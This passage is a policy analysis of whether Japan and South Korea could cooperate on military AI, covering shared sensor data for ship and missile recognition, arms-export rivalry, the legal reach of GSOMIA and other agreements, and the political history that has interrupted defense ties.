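Command systems are a poor place to start cooperating, even though the two programs look similar on paper. Each system has to fit its own country's chain of command, secret networks and arrangements with American forces. General-purpose models are not much better, because each military needs a model that is good at its own language and wants to control the systems that handle its secrets. The engineers could still compare ways of testing whether a model makes up facts or reveals restricted information.

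Small drones offer more scope for cooperation. Both militaries are about to put large numbers of them into units that have rarely used them, and both will have to deal with jamming, bad weather at sea and broken parts. A battery that loses half its capacity in the cold in one country will probably do so in the other, so sharing such results would save each side some failed trials. Sharing results on counter-drone systems would also help, though the ministries would have to be careful about revealing gaps in their defenses.

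The case for cooperating is strongest in target recognition, because each country has data that the other cannot easily collect itself. Hiring more programmers, for example, would not give Japan images of a ship taken from a South Korean patrol boat last winter.

### What another country's sensors can add

If Japan wanted a destroyer's camera to tell a certain type of North Korean patrol boat from a fishing boat, engineers might train a program on 1,000 photographs of the patrol boat and many more of fishing boats. If 950 of the 1,000 showed the patrol boat on a clear day and only 50 showed it in fog, the program would probably do well in clear weather and badly in fog. South Korea could offer 300 photographs of the same type of boat, all taken in fog off its own coast. The program would then have 350 foggy examples to learn from, seven times as many as before. Another 300 clear-day photographs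 would have increased the number of clear-day examples by less than a third.

The Korean pictures may also help by showing the patrol boat against different backgrounds. If almost every Japanese photograph of the boat has open sea behind it, the program may be recognizing the boat partly by the sea. Photographs of the same boat in front of a coastline make the sea a less useful clue, so the program has to rely more on the boat's shape.

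Combining the two countries' pictures can easily go wrong. Suppose South Korea shares its pictures of patrol boats but none of fishing boats, and Japan has few foggy pictures of fishing boats either. Nearly every foggy picture in the combined collection would then show a patrol boat, and the program might learn to treat fog as a sign of a patrol boat. It would do very well on a test drawn from the same collection, but at sea it would raise false alarms over fishing boats in fog.

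Labels can cause similar trouble. South Korean analysts might use "patrol boat" only for armed vessels and label unarmed ones of the same design "government ship", while Japanese analysts call them all patrol boats. The program would then be trained on two different labels for boats that look the same on camera. Image formats can also differ. Some thermal cameras show hot things as white and others as black, so a hot engine in one collection can look like a cold one in the other. Engineers can convert the images if they know which setting each camera used, but if nobody recorded it, they may have to check thousands of images by hand. If this work takes long enough, Japan might do better to spend the time taking its own photographs in fog.

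The two sides could measure whether the extra data helps. They would set aside some photographs from each country, train one version of the program with the partner's data and one without, and test both versions on those photographs, separately for fog and clear weather. A small trial with pictures of merchant ships, which nobody needs to keep secret, would show most of the problems with labels and formats. Sharing military sensor data would raise further questions about secrecy and who may use it.

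Missiles are a harder case than ships. A navy can photograph the same ship hundreds of times, but North Korea may have tested a new missile only a handful of times. If both countries recorded the same ten flights, they would have 20 recordings of only ten flights. The second view helps reconstruct each flight, especially the parts that one side could not see, but it cannot show how the missile behaves on a path it has never flown. For missiles, then, combining measurements during a launch probably helps more than sharing recordings to train AI.

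### Rivals in the arms market

Anything the two countries learn from each other could end up in products that compete for the same customers. South Korea won $15.4 billion in arms export orders in 2025, including a follow-on contract for K2 tanks for Poland. Ahn told the June meeting with industry officials that these orders made South Korea the fourth-largest arms exporter that year, and that the ministry would do everything it could to secure its place in the top four. Japan sells much less but has loosened its arms export rules. Its defense ministry wants 40 billion yen in 2027 for a fund that supports exports, and plans a state-backed corporation whose work would include promoting them.

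Japan and South Korea have already competed for arms sales. Australia considered South Korean frigates before it chose a Japanese design in August 2025. Drones and their software are an obvious next market, since both governments want their small companies and start-ups to grow through defense work. A camera system that recognizes ships in fog is valuable to any navy that operates in fog, and a South Korean company that had helped build one would be reluctant to see its method used in a Japanese frigate.

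This limits cooperation on finished software more than cooperation on data. Radar data on North Korean missiles is valuable, but nobody exports it as a product. The problem returns if officials pass the data to companies, which South Korea's ministry is trying to make easier for its own data. Japan would want to know whether images it shared could help a South Korean company win its next contract. The ministries could restrict shared data to government laboratories, but those may not have the best engineers.

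### Why not just work with the Americans?

A skeptic in either ministry could accept all of this and still argue that the time would be better spent working with the United States or domestic companies. A good deal of evidence supports that view. American forces already work with both militaries and have satellites that neither ally can match. Japan is buying its most expensive drones from an American company and developing its next fighter with Britain and Italy. It plans to start with existing foreign technology for the command system it needs most urgently. South Korea's plans depend on its own companies. It also has a combined command with the Americans, and the 2027 budget includes a new wartime information system for that command.

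American programs can also operate at a scale that two countries cannot. Both air forces fly the F-35A fighter, for example, and the F-35 program already collects maintenance data from its users around the world. Predictions of which parts will fail improve as more aircraft contribute data, so Japan and South Korea would gain little by setting up a smaller data pool between them.

The skeptic is probably right about large models, cloud systems and expensive aircraft, but the argument is weaker for local data. American satellites and ships pass through the area, while South Korean and Japanese coastal radars and patrol boats monitor their own waters every day. The United States could collect data from both allies and redistribute it, which might even solve the format problem, because both would have to use American formats. But the exchange would then depend on Washington's interest in it,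 and the events of August showed how quickly a president can change an arrangement that the South Korean military had counted on.

Japan and South Korea both have to design military units around a permanent shortage of young people, and they are starting at about the same time. The American armed forces have less reason to do this because the United States has a far larger population to recruit from and can draw on immigration, so they are not the best source of advice on this problem.

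The officials can work with more than one partner. Comparing lists of labels or the results of drone trials would occupy a few people for a few days and take no money from an American program or a South Korean start-up. The skeptic's argument is much stronger against a joint AI model or a shared command system, which would need years of work and a large budget, but neither ministry's published plans for 2027 include such a project.

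## The case for going further: what sharing military AI would require

Officials could compare labels or the results of drone trials without a new agreement. Some people in both countries think this contact is too little, and that Japan and South Korea should conclude firmer agreements before a crisis forces them to improvise. Their arguments are mostly about fuel, ports and air bases, with little about AI. The legal requirements for sharing AI are a separate question. The existing agreements permit much more than the ministers have announced.

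### Who wants firmer agreements

Japan still wants a supply agreement with South Korea, known as an acquisition and cross-servicing agreement (ACSA). Tokyo believes it would improve coordination between the two militaries and with the United States, according to The Korea Times (2026). Japan raised it in Singapore in May and again at the June 28 talks in Seoul, Herald Business reported in *Air force, navy and AI cooperation to expand*. President Lee has called an ACSA practically necessary but too unpopular in South Korea to conclude for now, according to Jiji Press' *S. Korean President Mentions Need for ACSA with Japan* (2026), and his defense ministry says it is not considering one.

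The analyst Ju Hyung Kim (2026), in *A Japan-South Korea ACSA Should Be Limited, Practical, and Politically Sustainable*, argues that an ACSA would serve South Korea's own interests. In a war with North Korea, American reinforcements would pass through Japan, where bases such as Yokosuka and Kadena would refuel and repair them. South Korea has little territory to retreat into, so it would depend on those bases too. With an ACSA, Seoul could ask Japan for support directly instead of relying on Washington to arrange it. Kim thinks this would matter most if a crisis over Taiwan broke out at the same time, stretching American ships, aircraft and supplies between the two.

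Kim also proposes limits. Japanese forces could not enter South Korean territory, waters or airspace unless Seoul asked them to, and ammunition would need separate approval. The two sides would start with disaster relief, peacekeeping and support for joint exercises, and only later extend the agreement to cover a war on the Korean Peninsula.

Yang Uk (2025), a research fellow at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul, asks for much more in *Join Hands with Japan to Build Asian NATO*. Yang points out that the agreement on military secrets does not provide for moving forces. If North Korean missiles disabled South Korea's main air bases, the South Korean air force would need to use Japanese ones. Yang therefore wants an ACSA and a reciprocal access agreement, which lets one country's forces use the other's bases and ports. Japan has such agreements with Australia, Britain and the Philippines.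 But Yang presents both agreements as steps toward an Asian NATO, and Kim expects Korean critics to attack even a limited ACSA as a backdoor alliance. Those critics could cite the title of Yang's article to support their charge.

Chatham House's *Securing the future of US–Japan–South Korea cooperation* (2025) makes a more modest recommendation, that the three countries hold their dialogues on economic security and on export controls twice a year. At Camp David in August 2023, the three governments promised "robust cooperation" on economic security and technology. Chatham House's *A guide to the Camp David agreement of August 2023* says the mechanisms they created were meant to align export controls and standards, among other things, but reports only that the commerce and finance ministers have each met "at least once". Japan and South Korea have often let their own dialogues lapse, so a fixed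 schedule would be worth having.

Neither Kim nor Yang proposes that the two countries build military AI together. Part of Kim's reasoning still applies, since Washington is the go-between for data as well as for supplies. But an ACSA would not let Japan and South Korea share data such as radar recordings. That requires agreements on secrets, which they already have.

### What the agreements on secrets allow

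The older route goes through the U.S. Department of Defense. Under the *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement* (2014) of the U.S., Japanese and South Korean defense ministries, Japan can give the department a secret report on a North Korean missile to pass to South Korea. The department assigns the report the equivalent American classification, marks it for sharing and sends it to Seoul. South Korea must then protect it under a 1987 agreement with the United States. Japan must protect South Korean reports sent the same way under its own 2007 agreement with the United States.

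The arrangement covers only North Korea's nuclear and missile threats, so a report on a Chinese aircraft carrier would not qualify. It isn't legally binding, and any of the three parties can leave by notifying the others.

Since November 2016 the two countries have also been able to share secrets directly under the General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), which has had a troubled political history. In a 2016 article for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, Sangbo Park argued that direct sharing would be more efficient than going through the United States and would help South Korea benefit from Japan's skill at tracking submarines. GSOMIA's text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Military Information*, covers any classified defense information that one side gives the other, whether or not it concerns North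 Korea, including electronic files, equipment and technology. The agreement has two levels of secrecy, equivalent to "secret" and "confidential" in English, and no category for top secret material.

GSOMIA tells the two governments how to look after each other's secrets but does not oblige either to share any. Several of its rules would matter a great deal for AI:

- The recipient may use the information only for the purpose for which it was provided. If South Korea sent Japan a radar recording to help assess one launch, Japan would need written approval to train a program on it.
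- The recipient may not release the information to any government, person or company of a third country without written approval. An American software company working for Japan's defense ministry would count as one.
- Contractors at home may see it, but only if their staff have security clearances and the government inspects their premises, both before they start and periodically afterwards.
- Once the recipient no longer needs the information for its original purpose, it must return or destroy it.

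The negotiators wrote the rules with documents and equipment in mind, requiring double envelopes for paper, sealed vehicles for hardware, and encryption and accredited computer systems for electronic files. But they also allowed the two defense authorities to add implementing arrangements, so Japan and South Korea could write rules for training data without negotiating a new treaty.

The third channel carries live warnings. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the three countries' defense chiefs agreed in November 2023 to start sharing data on North Korean missile launches in real time the next month. Live data helps each military work out where a missile is going while it is in the air. But permission to receive these warnings may not cover storing thousands of them and training a model on them. If GSOMIA's purpose rule applied to the data, Japan would have to ask for permission to use it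 that way.

In July 2024 the three defense ministers signed a memorandum that made much of this regular. Asia Business Daily's *Defense Ministers of Korea, the US, and Japan Sign 'Security Cooperation Framework'* reports that it covers policy consultations, the sharing of missile information, and exercises, which the three militaries now plan several years ahead. The article's English version also lists a regular "Defense Technology and Trade Meeting (DTT)", apparently a mistranslation of Defense Trilateral Talks, a forum on defense policy rather than technology. The memorandum gives officials more occasions to discuss AI, but nothing in the article suggests that it set up a way to develop technology together.

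### The two missing agreements

An ACSA would cover practical support, which Kim lists as fuel, food, transport, maintenance, medical care, communications and repairs. Japan already has ACSAs with eleven partners, by Kim's count. An agreement with South Korea could become useful once both militaries operate many drones, for example if a South Korean drone landed at a Japanese base with a broken motor during an exercise. It would not give South Korea access to the drone software Japan uses or the data behind it.

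Japan and South Korea also lack an agreement on the transfer of defense equipment and technology. Japan signs these with partners to settle how they may use what it sends them and whether they may pass it on. The most recent example is Japan's *Agreement Concerning the Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* with Canada, signed in Ottawa on January 27, 2026. It allows for joint research, development and production, among other projects. The two governments choose the projects, and a joint committee decides what equipment and technology each one requires. Each country may use the other's technology only for the agreed purposes and in keeping with the United Nations Charter, and needs the other's written consent to pass it to anyone else.

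The agreement with Canada names no project and provides no money. It refers to the two countries' other agreements for the protection of secrets. A similar agreement between Japan and South Korea would therefore work alongside GSOMIA rather than replace it.

Japan does not appear to have a defense equipment and technology transfer agreement with South Korea. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *Revision of the Defense Equipment and Technology Transfer System* (2026) lists the 17 countries that had such agreements as of April 2026, including the United States, Britain, India, Vietnam, Mongolia and Bangladesh, but not South Korea. The list also omits Canada, which had signed in January, so it evidently counts only agreements in force. In theory, a signed agreement with South Korea could be missing for the same reason, but neither government is known to have announced one since.

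### Japan's new export rules

Japan revised its arms export rules on April 21, 2026, and Koizumi mentioned the change when he spoke about equipment talks with South Korea in June. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* compares the old and new rules. Under the old rules, Japan could export finished military equipment only if it was for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance or minesweeping. The new rules mainly distinguish between arms, which can kill people or destroy things, and other equipment. Japan may send unarmed equipment to any country that cooperates with it on security, which presumably includes South Korea, but finished arms only to countries with a transfer agreement.

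| What Japan would send to South Korea | Before April 21, 2026 | Since April 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished equipment other than arms | Possible in the five categories | Possible in any category |
| Finished arms | Possible in the five categories | Not possible without a transfer agreement |
| Parts | Possible | Possible |
| Equipment the two develop together | Possible | Possible |

"Possible" means that the Japanese government may approve a transfer after examining it. The change for South Korea is smaller than the headlines about Japanese arms exports suggest, and the rules have become stricter in one respect. Japan now needs a transfer agreement to sell South Korea an armed minesweeping vessel, which in principle it could have sold without one under the old rules. But Japan could now supply unarmed equipment that fits none of the old categories, such as software for a headquarters.

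The Korean press was more interested in competition. *Japan's arms export revival sets up showdown with Korea* discusses Japan's efforts to sell weapons in Southeast Asia. It quotes Kim Ki-won, a professor of military studies, who advised South Korea not to worry too much and to focus on the defensive systems it is good at.

The row on joint development matters most for AI. Under Japan's National Security Council's *Implementation Guidelines for the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment* (2014), as amended in April, Japan can transfer even arms to a joint development partner without a transfer agreement. The guidelines define joint development broadly enough to include joint research between two governments and even the technical information needed for a feasibility study. So the lack of a transfer agreement would not stop Japan and South Korea from starting a research project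 on AI.

### A hypothetical model for identifying missile launches

Suppose the two ministries wanted to train a model to identify North Korean missile launches, though neither has announced such a project. The model would use the first seconds of radar and infrared data to classify the rising object as a ballistic missile, an artillery rocket or an aircraft. The table shows what the ministries would need at each step.

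| Step | Agreement or approval needed | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | None | Not needed |
| Sharing unclassified data | Simple terms of use | None published |
| Sharing classified data | GSOMIA, or the 2014 arrangement | Yes |
| Exchanging model weights | GSOMIA if the weights are secret; possibly export approval | GSOMIA yes; no known approval |
| Joint development | A project arrangement and Japanese export approval | No |
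| Fielding | Rules for any live data; a transfer agreement if Japan supplied finished arms of its own | Partly |

**Talks.** Officials could agree on what the model should do and how to measure its mistakes. A missed missile is far worse than a false alarm, but too many false alarms would lead operators to ignore the model. Japan's guidelines allow officials to share some technical information at this stage, on the ground that doing so has very little effect on Japan's security. The ministries appear to have reached this stage for AI in general, though perhaps not for missiles.

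**Sharing unclassified data.** Engineers could simulate launches using published estimates of each missile's range and speed, and add commercial satellite pictures of launch sites. They would quickly learn whether the two sides' software and labels are compatible, but little about real launches, because a model trained on a simulator also learns the simulator's errors. Even sharing this data could require American consent. If Japan bought the satellite pictures from an American company, the license might forbid passing them on.

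**Sharing classified data.** South Korea could now send real radar recordings under GSOMIA, with training and testing this model as the stated purpose. The hard part would be sorting them by origin. If South Korea had 500 recordings and 80 included measurements from American satellites, Seoul would need Washington's consent to share those 80 or would have to leave them out. The same would apply to anything South Korea had received from the Pentagon, including Japanese reports sent through the 2014 arrangement. If nobody had noted which recordings contained American data, someone would have to check all 500.

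The two ministries could avoid exchanging recordings by exchanging model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Each ministry would start with an identical copy of the model and train it at home on its own secret data. They would then send each other the weights and average them. If one weight came out at 0.40 in Seoul after training on 300 recordings, and at 0.60 in Tokyo after training on 100, the average, counting each recording equally, would be 0.45. Both sides would continue training from the averaged model and repeat the process many times.

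This method, known as federated learning, only partly protects secrets. Researchers have sometimes recovered training examples from a finished model. Anyone with the weights can also run the model on thousands of simulated launches and see which ones it misses. Both ministries would therefore probably classify the weights, and GSOMIA could then cover them.

But GSOMIA's rules are harder to apply to a model than to a file. Any document or storage medium that contains the other side's secrets must carry a label saying so, and the recipient must destroy such material in a way that prevents even partial reconstruction. It is unclear from the text whether a model that Japan trained on South Korean recordings would still "contain" them after Japan deleted the recordings. A strict reading might require Japan to retrain the model from scratch without the South Korean data, which could cost more than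 the data was worth. The two ministries would do well to decide this in an implementing arrangement before exchanging anything.

Export controls also matter at this step. The *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2014), from Japan's National Security Council, cover technology for the design, production or use of arms. That probably includes a model that helps an interceptor find its target, but may not include one that only alerts analysts. The Korea Economic Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that AI is undermining the assumption behind export controls that something physical crosses a border. Japan's rules don't depend on that assumption because they cover technology as well as equipment, but customs officers can't inspect a file of weights sent over a network.

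In **joint development**, the ministries would share a budget and a team. They would need a project arrangement setting out who pays, who owns the model and who may change it. GSOMIA requires each side to respect the other's patents and copyrights, but it does not cover who owns something they make together. If the team used American software or technical data on American radars, Washington would again have a say, because buyers of American defense equipment generally need US consent to pass such things to another country. Both countries' most capable destroyers use the American Aegis combat system, so the need for consent would be hard to avoid.

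Sales to other countries would cause a different problem. If Japan classed the finished product as arms, it could agree to exports only to countries with which it has a transfer agreement. In April there were 17 such countries, and Poland, one of South Korea's best customers, was not among them. A South Korean company might prefer to build a slightly worse model alone and remain free to sell it.

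Even close partners with the right treaties find such projects difficult. *Into gear*, a study of defense industrial cooperation among Australia, Japan and the United States, identifies barriers that include differing security rules for companies and a lack of shared military requirements. Korea Economic Institute's *The Future of U.S.-South Korea Defense Industry Cooperation on AI and Cybersecurity* recommends that South Korea and the United States make their command systems work together and align the cybersecurity certificates that defense companies need. Those two allies already have a combined command. Japan and South Korea, which do not, would have at least as much work to do.

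**Fielding.** The easiest arrangement would be for each military to run its own copy of the model on its own radar data, which would need no further agreement on sharing. If each copy also used the other military's live data, the ministries could build on the warning system that has operated since 2023, but the United States is part of that system and would have to agree to the change. An acquisition and cross-servicing agreement (ACSA) would matter only if one military's units serviced the other's equipment. A transfer agreement would be necessary only if Japan supplied finished arms it had developed without South Korea.

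The two countries could therefore cooperate quite far before the law stopped them, and for a warning model it may not stop them at all. They could already share secret data if both wanted to. This weakens the argument that they need a new treaty before they can cooperate seriously on AI. A transfer agreement would still help, because companies would know the rules on use and resale before they invested, and officials would not have to renegotiate them for every project. An ACSA would mainly show that South Korea's government was willing to publicly defend closer military ties with Japan.

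### How Canada compares

In February 2026, South Korea signed an agreement with Canada on protecting classified information while the two countries were also exploring cooperation on AI. Canada had signed its transfer agreement with Japan only weeks earlier. It made both agreements even though it is much further from North Korea than Japan or South Korea is and has less to gain from their radar data.

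When South Korea was working out rules for sharing secrets with Canada, it had already had such rules with Japan for more than nine years, under GSOMIA. South Korea and Canada were discussing AI at the same time, which suggests that they at least wanted the option of going beyond unclassified talks. With Japan, the rules came long before the AI talks, and in nearly a decade GSOMIA did not lead to any publicly known AI project. Serious work on military AI requires an agreement on secrets, but having one is weak evidence that the work will follow.

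Japan's experience with Canada also shows how quickly a transfer agreement can come into force once two governments want it. By June 24, 2026, four days before the Seoul meeting, Koizumi and his Canadian counterpart were welcoming their agreement's recent entry into force, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-Canada Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The agreement took effect less than five months after it was signed, though the negotiations took additional time. The two ministers still had to discuss what projects to use it for.

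Japan's transfer agreement with Britain better shows where such an agreement can lead. *Defense Equipment and Technology Cooperation*, from Japan's Ministry of Defense, shows that it took effect in July 2013, the same month the two countries began joint research on protection against chemical and biological weapons. They started work on an air-to-air missile in 2014 and on a future fighter in 2017. Japan and South Korea could likewise begin with something unthreatening, such as a program that spots people in the water, which would suit two navies that have just resumed rescue exercises.

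### Signs of a move beyond talks

The clearest sign of cooperation would be a named project with a budget and an office in charge. Even a small project, such as a shared set of test images of merchant ships with one official responsible on each side, would be better evidence than another statement in which the ministers promise to strengthen cooperation.

An implementing arrangement under GSOMIA that covered training data or model weights would be nearly as strong a sign, because officials would have no reason to write one unless they expected to exchange either. But the ministries might not publish it. A transfer agreement with South Korea would be easier to spot, because Japan signs these agreements publicly and the new one would appear on the government's list. It would suggest that the equipment talks Koizumi mentioned had become serious, though not necessarily that they concerned AI.

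Japan's trade ministry, METI, also reports every year on the defense transfers it has approved. Its *Annual Report on the Status of the Approval of Overseas Transfers* (2026) came out in April 2026 and covers the fiscal year that ended in March 2025. On that schedule, a transfer approved for a South Korean project in the summer of 2026 would not appear until the spring of 2028. The public would hear sooner if Japan approved an arms transfer after a review by its National Security Council, because the government must now notify parliament promptly.

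A change in Seoul's position on an ACSA would reflect politics more than AI. In *South Korea and Japan eye military logistics pact*, Choi reports that Ahn acknowledged in Singapore that he had discussed the agreement with Koizumi, the first such acknowledgment by a senior South Korean defense official. Ahn also urged caution.

President Lee is due to visit Japan in January 2027. He accepted the invitation when he met Takaichi in Manila on November 17, where they also promised closer cooperation on supply chains and energy security, as Yi (2026) reported in *Lee, Takaichi address upcoming US-China-Russia talks*. The defense ministers have tended to meet soon after the leaders do, so Ahn's successor, Kang Shin-chul, may have an early chance to decide whether to turn the exchange of views into a project.

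## The case for holding back: history, territory and interrupted cooperation

Japan and South Korea share so little more for political than legal reasons, since their existing agreements already let them share a good deal. President Lee expressed the cautious view on June 8, 2026, at a news conference marking his first year in office. The two navies had held their rescue exercise the day before, and Koizumi arrived in Seoul less than three weeks later.

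Asked about the supply agreement that Japan wants (the ACSA), Lee said there was a "practical necessity" for it but that many South Koreans still found it emotionally hard to accept, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea President Lee calls for fundamental fixes after ballot fiasco*. He had told Takaichi the same after their summit on May 19 in Andong, his hometown. Jiji Press noted that Lee had never before publicly acknowledged the need for the agreement. The South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh, cited in Global Times' *South Korean president says sincere apology from Japan for colonial rule* (2026), reported that his remarks were also the first official confirmation that the two leaders had discussed the agreement at a summit.

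Lee explained the refusal by comparing his country to a man whose attacker has put him in the hospital and now wants to shake hands. He said the two could become real friends only if the attacker apologized sincerely and promised never to do it again. "This is not about money. It is about sentiment," he added, as reported by Bahk (2026) in *President reaffirms phased approach toward NK denuclearization*.

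### Why consent might have to come first

If the two governments waited until South Koreans accepted a military agreement, they would get it later but could rely on it more. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so if much of the public resented the agreement, the next president could be someone who had campaigned against it. Japan would have planned around fuel, ports or data that Seoul could withdraw within a few years.

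The territorial dispute makes this unlike most military partnerships. South Korea stations police on Dokdo/Takeshima, and its forces regularly train to defend the islets. Japan is the country most likely to contest them. Sharing South Korea's photographs of patrol boats in fog would show Japan where South Korean ships patrol and how well their cameras work in bad weather. Nobody seriously expects a battle over the islets, and engineers could delete the locations before sending the pictures. Still, an officer responsible for defending the islets has a reason to hesitate about sharing the pictures with Japan that would not apply to sharing them with Canada.

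An apology matters in this argument partly as evidence of how Japan might act in the future. Japan is building up its forces quickly, and Koreans who worry about that want to know whether its leaders think the colonial period was wrong. Takaichi has given them little reassurance. According to the Associated Press report *Japan's Takaichi skips controversial Yasukuni Shrine visit* (The Korea Times, 2026), she has repeatedly resisted acknowledging Japan's wartime aggression and has said that her generation bears no responsibility for it and that she does not intend to apologize.

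That is also the main weakness of Lee's position. If a sincere apology is a precondition, the supply agreement is out of reach while Takaichi governs. Earlier Japanese leaders did apologize, notably in 1995 and in a joint declaration with South Korea in 1998, but the dispute continued. Lee did not explain what a new apology would have to contain or who would judge its sincerity. An undefined condition could delay cooperation indefinitely, including cooperation that would protect South Koreans.

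But Lee does not seem to apply the condition to everything. At a July 2025 news conference he quoted a saying that people who fight with their right hands should still hold each other's left, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. In June 2026 he again said that disputes over history and territory were no reason to abandon other cooperation. He let the rescue exercise and the talks on AI go ahead. In practice his condition seems to apply to agreements that would bring the two militaries visibly closer, which an exchange of views on AI does not do.

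Ahn, his defense minister, was more hopeful that contact would build trust. Yu reported that Ahn opened the June 28 talks with a saying that a path will form where none exists if people walk it often enough. Lee thinks contact can go only so far until the past is settled, but the two men could agree on the AI talks without resolving that difference.

### What South Koreans tell pollsters

South Koreans' opinion of Japan has rarely been better. In a 2026 survey by the East Asia Institute, a Seoul think tank, 54.3% had a good impression of Japan, the highest share since the survey began in 2013, according to Jiji Press' *Record 54 Pct of S. Koreans Have Good Impression of Japan* (2026). Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026) reports that respondents to a February poll rated Japan 5.11 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral. That was Japan's first score above neutral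 on record, though it was below the 5.90 for the United States. In a June 2025 poll, 55.2% called relations between the two countries good, the first majority in that poll since 1995, according to The Korea Times' *More than half of Koreans say Korea-Japan ties are good* (2025).

Korea Economic Institute of America (2026) reports the most favorable figure on defense. In its August 2025 survey, 79% of South Koreans supported trilateral military cooperation with Japan and the United States, which makes Lee's warning about public sentiment look exaggerated.

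But the poll questions differed slightly from the one Lee was answering. "Trilateral" cooperation includes the United States, which South Koreans like better than Japan. A person can want the three countries to share missile warnings and still object to a Japanese supply ship docking in Busan. People can also like Japan without trusting its military. Almost 72% of respondents to the East Asia Institute survey had visited the country, and among all respondents with a good impression of it, 66.9% mentioned kind and orderly people and 43.9% mentioned food and shopping.

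South Koreans also view Japan's leaders differently from the country itself. Takaichi scored 3.24 in the Asan poll, far below neutral, although this was the highest score of any foreign leader on the list.

These figures suggest that general hostility toward Japan is a weaker obstacle than it was, but they don't measure support for the supply agreement or for sharing military data. A government also has to consider how strongly people feel. If 60% mildly favor an agreement and 20% would march against it, a cautious president may well listen to the 20%, especially if many of them vote for his party.

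The timing of the East Asia Institute figure also matters. The figure probably comes from the institute's joint survey with International House of Japan. The South Korean part of that survey began on July 20 (International House of Japan, 2026), three weeks after Koizumi's friendly visit to Seoul and almost four weeks before his much less welcome visit to a shrine in Tokyo.

### Critics in Seoul and doubts in Tokyo

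Some South Korean civic groups want the government to stop military cooperation with Japan, not just delay it. Several of them rallied to demand this at Gwanghwamun in central Seoul on May 18, 2026, the day before Lee met Takaichi in Andong, according to *李在明要求日本* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao Wang. Their demand would cover talks on AI as well as fuel and ammunition. Park's *‘Attacker would need to say sorry’* (2026) reported that analysts still regarded closer defense ties as politically risky for Lee because of public resentment.

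Lee has voiced such opposition himself. In March 2023, when he led the opposition Democratic Party, President Yoon Suk Yeol met Japan's prime minister in Tokyo after proposing to compensate Korean victims of forced labor without requiring the Japanese companies to pay. Lee called the result the most shameful moment in South Korea's diplomatic history and accused the government of becoming "Japan's lackey", according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung*. He would now have trouble defending an agreement he might have condemned in those terms three years earlier.

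The same history could make Lee the best person to sign such an agreement. South Korea's conservatives have generally been more willing to work with Japan's military, so they would find it awkward to campaign against one he signed. A conservative president would probably face opposition from the whole Democratic Party as well as the civic groups. Supporters of closer ties might do better to persuade Lee than to wait for a friendlier government.

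In Japan, skeptics ask whether a South Korean promise will outlast the government that made it. In 2015 the two governments announced a "final and irreversible" settlement over the women whom Japan's wartime military had forced into brothels. South Korea's next government shut down the foundation that the settlement had created. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate forced laborers, although Japan maintains that the 1965 treaty settled such claims. South Koreans can reply that many victims rejected the 2015 settlement and that a president cannot overrule the courts. Lee told the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun in August 2025 that it would be undesirable to overturn agreements between the two states, but he cannot bind his successor.

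Japanese skeptics and South Korean advocates of public consent both predict that an agreement without broad support in South Korea will not last. The Japanese skeptics conclude that Tokyo should avoid depending on Seoul, while the South Koreans conclude that Seoul should not sign yet.

Chinese commentators have used the history question to argue against any military agreement between the two countries. In *Asian countries must never pave way for revival of Japanese neo-militarism*, Zhan (2026) called an ACSA a key step in Japan's effort to escape its postwar restrictions. Zhan also worried that Lee had not rejected it outright and might give in to pressure from Washington, Tokyo and South Korean conservatives. Global Times published the commentary on June 13, two weeks before Koizumi arrived in Seoul, so it was not a response to the AI talks. No Chinese or North Korean statement on the June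 28 meeting has surfaced, and the meeting's exchange of views gave both governments little to criticize.

China benefits when Japan and South Korea don't cooperate closely, so its commentary is poor evidence of what South Koreans think. It does show that other governments can exploit the historical disputes as long as they remain unsettled.

### Five interruptions since 2012

A cautious official could point to a long list of plans that historical or territorial disputes have stopped.

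| What set it off | What stopped | What resumed, and after how long |
|---|---|---|
| Public anger in South Korea, June 2012 | Signing of the agreement on military secrets; talks on supplies | Agreement on secrets signed after almost 4½ years; none on supplies yet |
| Radar incident, December 2018 | Much of the regular contact between defense officials | Ministers agreed on safety rules and regular talks after about 5½ years |
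| Trade and forced labor, summer 2019 | Renewal of the agreement on secrets (GSOMIA) | Provisional reprieve after 3 months; full restoration after 3 years and 7 months |
| Flight near Dokdo/Takeshima, autumn 2025 | Refueling in Japan; a rescue exercise | Refueling after less than 3 months; exercise after about 7 |
| Shrine visit, August 2026 | Koizumi's expected trip to a forum in Seoul | Vice ministers met after 24 days; ministers spoke by video after 31 |

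**The failed agreements of 2012.** The two governments had been negotiating one agreement on secrets and another on supplies. Seoul set aside the supply agreement, which was more sensitive, and tried to complete the one on secrets quickly. The cabinet approved it on June 26 without announcing that it was on the agenda. When the public found out, the secrecy caused nearly as much anger as the content, and South Korea called off the signing on June 29, less than an hour before the ceremony. (Huaqiao Wang writes that the supply agreement collapsed at the last minute, apparently confusing the two.) President Lee Myung-bak's visit to the disputed islets in August made matters worse. The two countries did not sign the agreement on secrets until November 2016, after North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons in one year.

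This case is a warning for the talks on AI, which the ministries have barely publicized. The lack of publicity may prevent protests for now, but if the ministries announced a finished data-sharing arrangement, critics could complain about secrecy, as they did in 2012. Publishing a short summary of each round would take little effort and make that complaint harder to sustain.

On December 20, 2018, a Japanese patrol plane flew near a South Korean destroyer that was helping a North Korean fishing boat. Japan accused the destroyer's crew of pointing fire-control radar at the plane. This kind of radar is used to aim weapons, so a crew that detects it has reason to fear an attack. South Korea denied the accusation and complained that the plane had flown dangerously low. Both countries published videos, but these did not resolve the dispute.

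In January 2019, Japan proposed comparing its recording of the radar signals with the destroyer's own records. South Korea refused, objecting that Japan was asking for too much information about the ship's radar. GSOMIA had been in force for more than two years and could have protected both sets of data, but the two navies chose to keep their sensor data to themselves rather than check the facts. A joint project on target recognition would require a similar exchange, though in a friendlier atmosphere and about other countries' ships.

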